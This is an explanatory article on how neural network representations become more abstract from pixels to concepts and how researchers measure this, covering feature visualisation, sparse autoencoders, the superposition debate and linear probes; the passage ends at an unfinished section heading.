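# Abstraction in neural networks: how learned representations move from pixels to objects and concepts, and how this is measured

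## What does it mean for a network's representation to be abstract?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "mug", through many intermediate lists of numbers. These lists are abstract to the degree that they track objects and kinds of object rather than the brightness and colour of particular pixels. Nobody writes the lists by hand. *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) explains that no programmer has managed to capture in code what makes something a cat, and that networks learn the category from millions or billions of example pictures. Finding out what else they learn in the process takes experiments. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy have all studied the question, often using "abstract" to mean different things.

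### Layers, activations and training

A network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a set of simple units. A unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function to the sum. In the form that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) give in their review *Deep learning*, unit k computes

zₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖ yⱼ and yₖ = max(0, zₖ),

where the yⱼ are the outputs of the layer below and the wⱼₖ are the weights. The number yₖ is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights. The network produces an output for an example, an objective function measures how far that output lies from the desired one, and a procedure called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to find which way each weight should move to shrink the error. Every weight then moves a little, and the cycle repeats over many batches of examples.

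A layer's representation of an image is the list of the layer's activations for that image. Most measures of abstraction treat this list of n numbers as a point in n-dimensional space. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so it starts as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and each layer maps it to a point in a new space. Abstraction depends on which images end up close together. LeCun and colleagues give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. In pixel space, images of two Samoyeds in different poses can be far apart, while images of a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose are close together. To name the animals correctly, a network has to map the two Samoyeds to nearby points and the wolf to a more distant one.

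All the views of one kind of thing form a cloud of points, which Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, call an object manifold. Recognition is the geometric problem of separating these clouds. The easiest separation is linear, with a flat boundary w·h = b that leaves the dogs on one side and the cats on the other. Here h is the list of activations, and w and b are fixed. In pixel space the clouds wind through one another, so no flat boundary separates them. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), borrows a comparison from neuroscience and likens them to sheets of paper crumpled into a single ball, which the layers have to unfold.

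A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, layer after layer. A filter is a small grid of weights, and sliding it over the image produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The same filter can be used everywhere because a pattern can appear anywhere in the image. Pooling units then take the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the map, so a slight shift of the pattern hardly changes the output. Since every layer draws on neighbourhoods of the layer below, the area of the original image that can affect a unit grows with depth.

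A vision transformer can combine information from distant parts of an image in its first layer, whereas a convolutional network, with its built-in bias towards neighbours, would need several layers. The transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels (196 patches for the photograph above), and turns each into a list of numbers that includes its position. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each patch exchange information with every other. For each patch, the network uses current activations to score how relevant every other patch is, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds a mixture of the other patches in those proportions. Language models apply the same mechanism to pieces of words, which is one reason researchers can use many of the same measures on both kinds of model.

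The training target matters as well as the architecture. In supervised training, people label every image. Self-supervised training derives its target from unlabelled data. One kind is masked reconstruction, used by the masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides most of an image's patches (three quarters in the standard recipe) and learns to fill in the missing pixels. Another is self-distillation, in which the network learns to give matching outputs for different crops of one image. In the DINO models, a "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" that received a different crop, and the teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. Image-text training matches images to their captions. CLIP learns to place an image near its own caption and far from the other captions in the batch, while SigLIP scores each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch.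 Filling in pixels requires exact colours and positions, which are mostly unnecessary for matching captions, so there is some reason to expect the two kinds of training to produce different representations.

### One image, from pixels to "mug"

A network given a photograph of a white mug on a dark desk receives only pixel values. Along the left side of the mug, the brightness might jump from 0.2 to 0.8. A 3-by-3 filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right gives 3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.8 at that edge, and 0 on the bare desk, where left and right are equal. The filter's output map marks places where brightness increases from left to right, whether the edge belongs to a mug or a fridge. Researchers study this early step by searching for the images that most strongly activate a single unit. They also train sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite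 a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and look at what activates each feature.

LeCun and colleagues write that the next layer typically detects arrangements of edges and that a later one may assemble these into parts of familiar objects. For the mug, those parts would be the ellipse of the rim and the loop of the handle. To find out what information a layer holds, researchers train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the layer's frozen activations. If the probe can correctly predict which side the handle is on, or what colour the glaze is, the layer holds that information in an easily readable form.

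A network can represent an object's parts without representing the object as a whole. To represent the whole mug, it must group the handle, rim and body together and separate them from the desk, even when a pencil in front splits the visible part of the mug in two. Tests of object binding check for this grouping. Tests of configural shape check whether the overall arrangement of the parts affects the network's response. For example, an experimenter might move the handle to the inside of the cup without changing how each piece looks locally, then see whether the network still responds as if to an ordinary mug.

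At the last step, the concept, the representation of "mug" should stay the same for a tin mug seen from above, a line drawing and perhaps the written word. Cross-condition generalisation measures this by training a classifier to tell mugs from bowls using only examples on desks, and then measuring its accuracy on those in sinks. The related abstraction score measures how nearly parallel the mug-versus-bowl directions are in the two settings. Representational alignment compares two systems, such as a network and a person, by whether both treat a mug as more similar to a teacup than to a vase.

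### Four senses of "abstract"

These tests measure more than one property. Researchers use "abstract" for at least four: invariance to nuisance changes, grouping into objects, encoding of general categories, and a code that carries over to new contexts. A network can have any one of these without having all the others.

Invariance is the oldest of the four in machine learning. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, describes more abstract concepts as generally invariant to most local changes in the input. Vision researchers call the unwanted changes nuisance variables, and the standard examples are position, size and rotation. Buckner treats growing tolerance to them as the core of what convolutional networks do, and uses it to answer an old puzzle. John Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene but "all and none of these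 at once", and George Berkeley mocked him for it. On Buckner's reading, the general idea can be a region of the network's space where triangles of every sort land near one another, rather than a picture of an impossible triangle. Buckner adds that everyday kinds such as chairs share no perfectly invariant property, so for them tolerance has to come in degrees.

A network can tolerate variation in its input without forming general categories. In the network described in Fukushima's *Neocognitron* (1980), each final cell responds to only one of the training patterns, wherever it appears and despite small changes in its size or shape. Nothing in the network groups patterns that look different into one category, as the concept "mug" groups tin and porcelain mugs.

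*Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) distinguishes "stuff", such as textures and materials, which a system can describe by summary statistics, from "things", which it picks out as individuals. The criterion for a thing is physical cohesion. If you pull on one part, whatever comes along is the object. On this account, object representations let perception go beyond the current input. They bind parts together and fill in hidden ones. They also keep track of a ball when it rolls behind a box and help predict where it will come out. They reduce a million signals from the retina to a few entities that a person or a robot can name, act on and reason about, and they may make knowledge about one object easier to reuse in another scene.

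A network can name the contents of a photograph without dividing the scene into objects. Peters and Kriegeskorte point out that convolutional networks do this by pooling local features over the image, which distinguishes categories surprisingly well. Their conclusion dates from 2021 and concerns convolutional networks that process each image in a single pass, so it does not settle the matter for current vision transformers. A network can also separate objects without categorizing them. Some networks have "slots", separate sets of units that each hold one object, and a mechanism that routes every part of the image to a slot. Such routing can keep a ball apart from a box even if the network has no code for "ball" or "box". People do something similar in an example that Peters and Kriegeskorte take from earlier psychologists. Onlookers who see a bird, then a plane, then Superman are following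 one object the whole time, even though the category they assign to it changes twice.

Neuroscientists most often use "abstract" in a different sense. According to *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), a system represents a concept abstractly when the directions that encode the concept in different contexts line up.

| Image | Activations in network A | Activations in network B |
|---|---|---|
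| Mug on a desk | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Bowl on a desk | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Mug in a sink | (0, 1) | (1, 5) |
| Bowl in a sink | (0, −1) | (−1, 5) |

In network A, the sum of the two activations is positive for both mugs and negative for both bowls, so a linear probe trained on examples from both settings classifies every image correctly. A classifier trained only on desk images relies on the first number, which is 0 for both mug and bowl in the sink, so it does no better than chance there. The step from bowl to mug is (2, 0) on the desk and (0, 2) in the sink, which are at right angles. Network A therefore represents the category but has no carry-over. In network B, the step is (2, 0) in both settings, and a classifier trained on the desk works in the sink without further training. The second number still indicates the setting, so B has carry-over without invariance.

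Chung and Abbott likewise note that, in recordings from the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus and in trained networks, a code can be abstract in this sense without discarding the other variables. In 2012, *Representation Learning* had already distinguished invariant features, which lose information, from "disentangled" ones, which retain the underlying factors and separate them. It favored disentangling because it is often hard to know in advance which factors a later task will need. Accuracy at naming objects, the usual measure for image networks, is therefore direct evidence only for the category sense.

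### The layered hierarchy as a hypothesis

The idea that abstraction rises layer by layer goes back to work on vision in cats. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from 303 cells in anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen. They classed 233 cells as simple. A simple cell has zones where light excites it and zones where light inhibits it, with straight borders between them, so it responds best to a slit or an edge at one angle in one place. Turning the slit by about 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. The other 70 cells were complex. One of these needed a horizontal slit, but its exact position within a field 3 degrees across was not critical. Buckner recounts the interpretation that followed, in which complex cells pool the output of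 many simple cells and the same arrangement might repeat further up the visual system.

Fukushima implemented this arrangement in a program called the Neocognitron. It alternates layers of S-cells, which learn to detect a feature at one location, with layers of C-cells, each of which responds strongly whenever at least one S-cell in its neighbourhood does. The neighbourhoods widen with depth until each cell in the last layer covers the whole input. Modern convolution and pooling derive from these two cell types. Fukushima conceded that the Hubel–Wiesel hierarchy in its original form did not fit the biology, since some complex cells receive connections that bypass the simple cells, but he kept it as an outline of the main flow of information.

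In the 2010s the hierarchy became a general account of why deep networks work. *Representation Learning* said that deep architectures "can potentially" lead to progressively more abstract features, meaning features more removed from the data. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) called the automated discovery of abstraction the central concept behind all deep learning, and described the usefulness of abstract representations as a "belief". LeCun and colleagues didn't hedge in their definition of deep learning, in which each module transforms its input into a representation at "a higher, slightly more abstract level". By 2026 the idea was familiar enough that *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) mentions it in passing as a central principle of deep learning, citing the earlier reviews.

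None of these passages includes a way to measure abstraction, so their claims are hard to test. The claim becomes testable once someone picks a sense of "abstract" and derives a prediction from it, for instance that tolerance to shifts in position increases from each layer to the next, or that a probe for "mug" is more accurate in deeper layers. The claim could hold for some senses and not others.

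Early evidence from residual networks counts against the strictest version, in which each layer adds a new level of abstraction. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) reasoned that if every layer computed a completely new set of features, deleting one would give the next layer an input unlike any in its training, and performance should collapse. They cite experiments by Veit and colleagues, who found this collapse in a 15-layer VGG network, an older design. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, deleting any one layer raised the error to around 90%, the same as guessing. In a residual network, each block adds a correction F(x) to its input x and passes on x + F(x), and deleting almost any block did only minor damage. Veit and colleagues also shuffled layers of a 110-layer residual network, and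 the error rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling.

Greff and colleagues explain this by grouping the blocks into stages, within which the representation stays the same size. They propose that all the blocks in a stage refine estimates of the same features, and that the level of abstraction changes only between stages. If so, the average gap between a block's estimate and the stage's final value should be zero. They measured this gap on 5,000 images in a 50-layer residual network. It was close to zero in the first three of the four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. The fourth stage fit the prediction less well because its estimates tended to be too low.

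This is evidence against each layer being a separate level of abstraction, but it is compatible with a coarser hierarchy of a few levels, which may be enough for the reviews' arguments. It is hard to apply to newer designs. The layers of a standard vision transformer also add corrections to their input, but they all have the same width, so Greff and colleagues' account doesn't predict where the level of abstraction should change.

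## What do single neurons and learned features respond to at each depth?

Greff and colleagues' experiments suggest that a deep network has a few levels of features, fewer than it has layers, but they don't show what any level contains. To find out, researchers identify which images make single units respond. Most of the evidence that networks progress from edges to objects comes from this kind of work, so that evidence is only as reliable as the methods used.

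### Working out what a unit stands for

The simplest way to find what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of images through the network, record the unit's activation on each, and look at the images with the highest values. In a convolutional network, the unit is usually a channel, meaning one filter applied at every position. If the sixteen strongest images all contain mugs, the channel may stand for mugs, but it may instead stand for saucers or the ellipse of a rim, which appear in the same photographs. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that the collection may not contain what the unit responds to most strongly.

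Activation maximisation, which Erhan and colleagues proposed in 2009, makes an image instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise x and keeps the network's weights fixed. At each step it computes how the unit's activation f(x) would change with every pixel, and moves the pixels a little in the direction that raises it:

x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x,

where η is the size of the step. This is the training procedure with the roles swapped, since the image changes and the weights don't. On raw pixels the result is usually a field of fine noise that excites the unit strongly and means nothing to a person. Zhu and Cangelosi get round this in two ways. They adjust the waves of different fineness that add up to the image, instead of its pixels, and they randomly shift, scale or rotate the image at each of 1,000 steps, so that only patterns that survive those changes can grow. The pictures become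 readable, but partly because the experimenters have built in their own idea of what a picture should look like.

*Network Dissection* (Bau and colleagues, 2017) replaces the experimenter's eye with a score. It needs a collection of images in which people have marked the objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit k, the method sets a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. It then scales the unit's activation map up to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. If Mₖ(x) is the marked area in image x, and L_c(x) is the area that people labelled as concept c, the score is

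IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

This is the intersection over union, the area in both sets divided by the area in at least one. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Each unit takes the label with the highest score and counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two areas of equal size reach it when less than 8% of each overlaps the other. The method can also only assign labels that annotators drew, so a unit that responds to V-shaped outlines would get the name of the object that matched best, even if the match was poor.

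A sparse autoencoder drops the assumption that the single unit is the right thing to label. It approximates a layer's list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, write this as

x ≈ x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b,

where dᵢ is the direction for feature i, fᵢ(x) ≥ 0 is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training minimises

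‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalizes total activity, which pushes most features to zero. The weight λ sets the balance between the two. Suresh and colleagues train a separate autoencoder, with a dictionary of 49,152 features, for each layer of a CLIP vision transformer whose layers output 768 numbers per patch.

Someone still has to work out what each feature means, using one of the earlier methods. In *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, Jensen (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a small DINOv3 model, which summarises an image in 384 numbers, and got about 12,000 directions. Jensen then synthesised an image for each. One direction produced corn kernels and another a triumphal arch, and optimising for both produced an image captioned "Kernel Arch". The images tend to be oversaturated, and they duplicate or misplace objects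 even when the target is an ordinary photograph. Jensen attributes these flaws mostly to the synthesis.

### From edges to objects

The standard account of how features change with depth dates from the 2010s. Zeiler and Fergus (2014) projected activations in a convolutional network back into pixel space. They found edges and colours in the first layer, corners in the second, then textures such as meshes, then dog faces and birds' legs, and finally whole objects in different poses. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used activation maximisation on GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and arranged the results in a similar sequence of edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects. Bau and colleagues counted the detectors for each type of concept in the networks they scored. Colour and texture detectors dominated the early layers, and object and part detectors became common only near the end.

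Zhu and Cangelosi found much the same in MobileNet, a small convolutional network. Channels in the first three blocks produce edges, gradients and fine textures. Those in the middle blocks produce honeycombs, grids and spirals, and those in later blocks produce fur, eyes and radial shapes that could be flowers or faces. The architecture of convolutional networks guarantees part of this progression, because an early unit receives input from only a small area of the image and couldn't respond to a whole mug however it was trained.

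Vision transformers are a better test because they have no such limit. In ViT-B/16, a standard model, Zhu and Cangelosi report dots, lines and stripes in layers 1 and 2 and more structured groupings in layers 3 and 4. By layer 5, they find complex patterns spread over the whole image, which they take as a sign of "latent object-level abstractions". So fine texture seems to come first even when the architecture doesn't require it. The evidence for the rest of the progression is weaker, because it covers only five of the twelve layers and consists of two researchers' descriptions of synthetic images, with no score to check them against.

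### Tracing the route to an abstract concept in CLIP

A unit can respond to something that does not affect the network's output. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, therefore weighted features by how much they contribute to the output. They studied how CLIP recognises concepts such as "angry", which have no definite appearance and are scarce in its training captions. They hypothesise that CLIP relies on something concrete that stands in for the concept, as fire stands for anger, a kind of substitution linguists call metonymy.

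They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract words and traced circuits for a sample of them. To get readable features, they used transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. Each transformer layer has an attention step followed by a small network, the MLP block, that processes each patch separately. A transcoder learns to reproduce the block's output from its input using a few active features, so it can stand in for the block's computation. A language model labelled what was visible in each icon and sorted the labels into perceptual (colour, shape, texture), object, abstract and textual categories. They then gave each feature the labels whose presence best tracked its activation.

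The last step is to hand out credit. The strength of the link from feature s to a later feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · ∂aₜ/∂aₛ,

the activation of s multiplied by how sensitive t is to it. Credit starts at 1 on the output and flows backwards, and each feature divides its credit among the features that raised it. If "upset face" contributed 3 to the output "angry" and "fire" contributed 1, they would receive 0.75 and 0.25 and pass those amounts further down.

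Perceptual features dominated at every depth, but the share of object, abstract and textual features grew gradually. Most of the credit was in the first half of the network, with peaks at layers 0–1 and 4–5 and a sharp fall after layer 6. Many routes were perceptual from start to finish, while others passed through object features. The features' similarity in meaning to the final concept did not rise steadily, but peaked early on some routes and dipped in the middle before recovering on others.

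Ding and colleagues also tested whether these routes affect the model's output. When they added strong noise to features carrying half the credit, the probability of the correct word fell roughly sevenfold, while the same noise on random features had almost no effect. Human judges found that 74.6% of the high-credit features on which they agreed had a specific relation to the target concept, such as fire to anger, compared with 22.9% of mismatched pairs. DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, showed the same broad trend across layers.

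This changes the older picture quite a bit, because objects and abstract concepts become more prominent with depth but don't replace colours and shapes. It is unclear how far the result extends to photographs, since icons are mostly flat colour and outline, which may inflate the perceptual share. The labels are decent but imperfect, matching the human majority on 84.6% of the items where the annotators had one. The transcoders are approximations, and they are sparse only in a relative sense, with as many as 1,024 features active at once.

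### One concept as photograph, drawing and word

If a unit stands for a concept, it should respond to the concept in any form. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known examples. One neuron in a convolutional version of CLIP responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider", and Spider-Man, both in costume and in drawings. These images share no low-level feature. The same property makes the model easy to fool. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

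Ding and colleagues' circuits suggest that a network can reach the same concept by different routes from pictures and from words. For icons that consist mainly of a written word, the route runs from strokes and colours to textual features, and these routes form a cluster well apart from the rest. The shift towards text was much weaker in DINOv2. Caption training is a likely reason for the difference, since it rewards a network for using words in a picture as clues to the caption, but the two models also differ in other ways.

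Language models have features that are general in a similar way. In 2024, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on its model Claude Sonnet and identified millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to a summary in the online discussion *i am the golden gate bridge*, these features respond to text in different languages and to images.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) measured how commonly features are shared between languages. The researchers had paragraphs translated between English, French and Chinese and recorded which features were active for each version. They then calculated the intersection over union, this time for features instead of pixels, by dividing the number active in both languages by the number active in at least one. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared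 more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. This fits the idea that larger models form more general concepts, but the comparison involves only two models, each with its own separately trained dictionary, and some of the difference could come from the dictionaries.

### The case for superposition

Most of this research since 2023 has used learned features because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable. The standard example of such a neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic, and the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as representing more features, each as a direction, than the network's activations have dimensions.

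In a small example from Jensen, a network learns to compress ten kinds of handwritten digit into two numbers. Each digit gets its own direction in the plane. If the ten directions are evenly spaced, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, and a reading taken along one picks up cos 36° ≈ 0.81 of its neighbour's signal. This interference shrinks quickly with more dimensions. Two random directions in a 384-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 1/√384 ≈ 0.05, so thousands of features fit as long as only a few are active at once.

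Under superposition, features need not correspond to individual neurons, so each neuron responds to an arbitrary mixture of features. Early attempts to interpret neurons seemed consistent with this. Anthropic (2023) concluded from a small one-layer language model that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project from the same year could explain about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Both numbers appear in an essay by a researcher who started the OpenAI project and has since changed position.

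### The InceptionV1 re-analysis

That researcher is Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread their own best examples. According to Cammarata, neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape. The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, lists some of what activates it: fox faces, flames, pointed car fronts and the spray from a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels reduce its activation.

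Feature visualisation is partly to blame when a neuron wrongly appears to respond to animals. InceptionV1's training images contain far more dogs than cars, so a synthesised image easily drifts towards dog features, such as whiskers and fur, and stays there. 高 describes two remedies: keeping the synthesis close to the activations that real images produce, and looking at what suppresses a neuron as well as what excites it. In a second famous case, a car feature seemed to be hidden among "dog neurons". Cammarata's team used automated agents to trace gradients through the circuit and switch off parts of it. The "dog neurons" apparently respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, and later layers separate the cars from the dogs. This was the only circuit of its kind that Cammarata and Olah published, and Cammarata knows of no other.

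Cammarata also retrained the network with architectural improvements from later years, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. In a harsher test, Cammarata cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The ten neurons stayed interpretable, although superposition would predict that each would respond to a mix of unrelated features. They responded to broader features than before, and one combined ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

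The retraining is good evidence that polysemantic neurons are avoidable, but it is less clear that superposition was never the cause. The 99–100% figure is for the improved architecture, and the original design still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it. The squeezed layer is also a mild test, because superposition works best for features that are rarely active together, and nearly every photograph contains curves. The foxes and fireboats for 4e:55 are hand-picked examples, as the cats and cars were, and a broad enough description will cover almost any set of examples.

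Neuron 4e:55 is in the seventh of InceptionV1's nine main modules, where, on the classic view, neurons should respond to parts and objects. If the V-shape interpretation is right, this neuron instead has one clear function, detecting a geometric shape, which shows that a neuron can be easy to interpret without being abstract.

### One job per neuron in language models?

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata notes that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. He attributes most of the apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related patterns during training.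 For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working with Anthropic, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the model's output. By the output measure, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to a question about password-cracking software and to another about the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. It therefore has a single function, although its inputs make it look polysemantic and the two cases share only a word, not a concept. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the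 network. This fits the evidence from residual networks that neighbouring layers refine a shared representation.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the descriptions. Given only a written description of a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage or a random piece of text would activate it, though random text makes the comparison easy. In a harder test, the researchers silenced the neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which recovered 73% of the recoverable damage. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised Qwen's prediction error by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

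inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* with the same sparsity test on 23 open models, holding the rise in error at 2.9%. The share of neurons a model needs does fall with size in all four families of conventional models. But the number it needs for each piece of text keeps growing, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron were perfectly readable, an explanation with 286,000 parts wouldn't be much use to a person.

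Other specialists doubt the larger claims. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) cites an MIT Technology Review report that quotes several of them. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata concedes that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

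### Problems with learned features, and some middle positions

Sparse autoencoders can produce features that look interpretable even when trained only on noise. Suresh and colleagues trained them on CLIP's activations for 1.3 million images of random noise, then found the real photographs that most activated each feature. They called a feature interpretable if the labels of its top 16 photographs were very similar in meaning, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.75. Many features met this threshold. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the transformer imposes familiar concepts on meaningless input. Whatever the explanation, similarity among a feature's top images doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features CLIP uses on photographs.

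A stricter test is to add a feature's direction to the activations for 32 unrelated photographs and require all 32 to change to that feature's label. Some of the noise features also passed this test, particularly in the early and middle layers, so they affect what CLIP outputs. But the dictionary varied between training runs. Two sets of autoencoders trained on noise with different settings shared 35% of their concepts in the first three layers, 14% around layers 5 and 6, and 25% in deeper layers.

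Learned features may not be sparser than neurons, although greater sparsity was one of the main reasons to use them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder does.

Some researchers use units that fall between single neurons and learned features. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, 2026) ties concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation, so weak and strong responses from the same neuron can represent different concepts. Altering only the relevant range disrupts other concepts much less than silencing the whole neuron. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) builds features from groups of neurons that are active together, and these features steer language models better than those from sparse autoencoders. Related concepts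 share some of the same groups, which suggests a hierarchy within a single layer.

The two camps may also be describing different parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. It needs compression much more than the neurons do, because in a standard vision transformer such as ViT-B/16, all 36,864 MLP neurons across the twelve layers write to the same 768 numbers per patch.

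## What information does each layer hold, and what does it drop?

Researchers can measure what all of a layer's activations together reveal about the image without settling whether neurons or learned features are the better way to divide the layer into interpretable pieces. The usual tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

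### Reading a layer with a linear probe

To probe layer k, an experimenter freezes the network, runs labelled images through it and records the activations hₖ. The probe turns these into a probability for each class,

p = softmax(W hₖ + b),

where softmax converts a list of scores into positive proportions that add up to one. Training adjusts only W and b, so the network stays exactly as it was. The experimenter measures the probe's accuracy on new images, does the same for every layer and plots accuracy against depth. Early layers can have millions of activations, which would let a probe simply memorise its training images, so Alain and Bengio reduced each channel of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, to a single number. They then trained probes to name the category of photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories.

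| Position in ResNet-50 | Probe error |
|---|---|
| Input pixels | 0.99 |
| End of first stage | 0.88 |
| End of second stage | 0.76 |
| End of third stage | 0.51 |
| End of fourth stage | 0.31 |

Most of this improvement happens inside the stages, where Greff and colleagues think the blocks only refine existing features. The error barely changes between the last block of the second stage (0.76) and the first block of the third (0.77). This is compatible with their view, because a better estimate of the same feature is easier to decode with a probe.

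It may seem odd that deeper layers reveal more about the category, since no layer can add information about the image. If Y is computed from X, and Z from Y alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Alain and Bengio explain the difference with a photograph of a lion. The raw bytes of the image file contain everything the picture does, but only the picture lets a person recognise the lion in time to escape. A probe measures this kind of convenience, and the total amount of information can fall while convenience rises.

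Some of the ease with which a probe can read information from a layer doesn't come from training. In a small network for handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random. A probe result therefore needs to be compared with one from an untrained network.

### Can the probe learn the task by itself?

The main objection to probing is that a powerful probe can learn the task from any layer that preserves its input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this on ELMo, an early language model, using probes that label each word's part of speech. They built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy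 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity (the difference) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its extra 0.1 points of accuracy may reflect only more memorization. Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their order by accuracy. On ELMo's second layer, linear probes were slightly less accurate than on the first (96.6%) but more selective (31.4 points).

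*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for always giving a word the same label, even though a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best model for a control task therefore only has to memorise each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations instead. This measure accounts for how hard the probe is to describe as well as its mistakes.

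For image networks, researchers can compare several types of probe and run each on a network with random weights. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) does both for a 12-layer vision transformer, using probes that estimate how far parts of a scene are from the camera. The best linear probe, at layer 8, was off by 0.875 metres on average. The error on the random network was only about 1.1 metres, because position in the picture is already a clue to distance. A nonlinear probe with 257 times as many parameters did slightly worse than the linear one, so the trained network's advantage is unlikely to come from the probe itself. These checks don't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes, as Ding and colleagues did with CLIP.

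### Which images end up close together?

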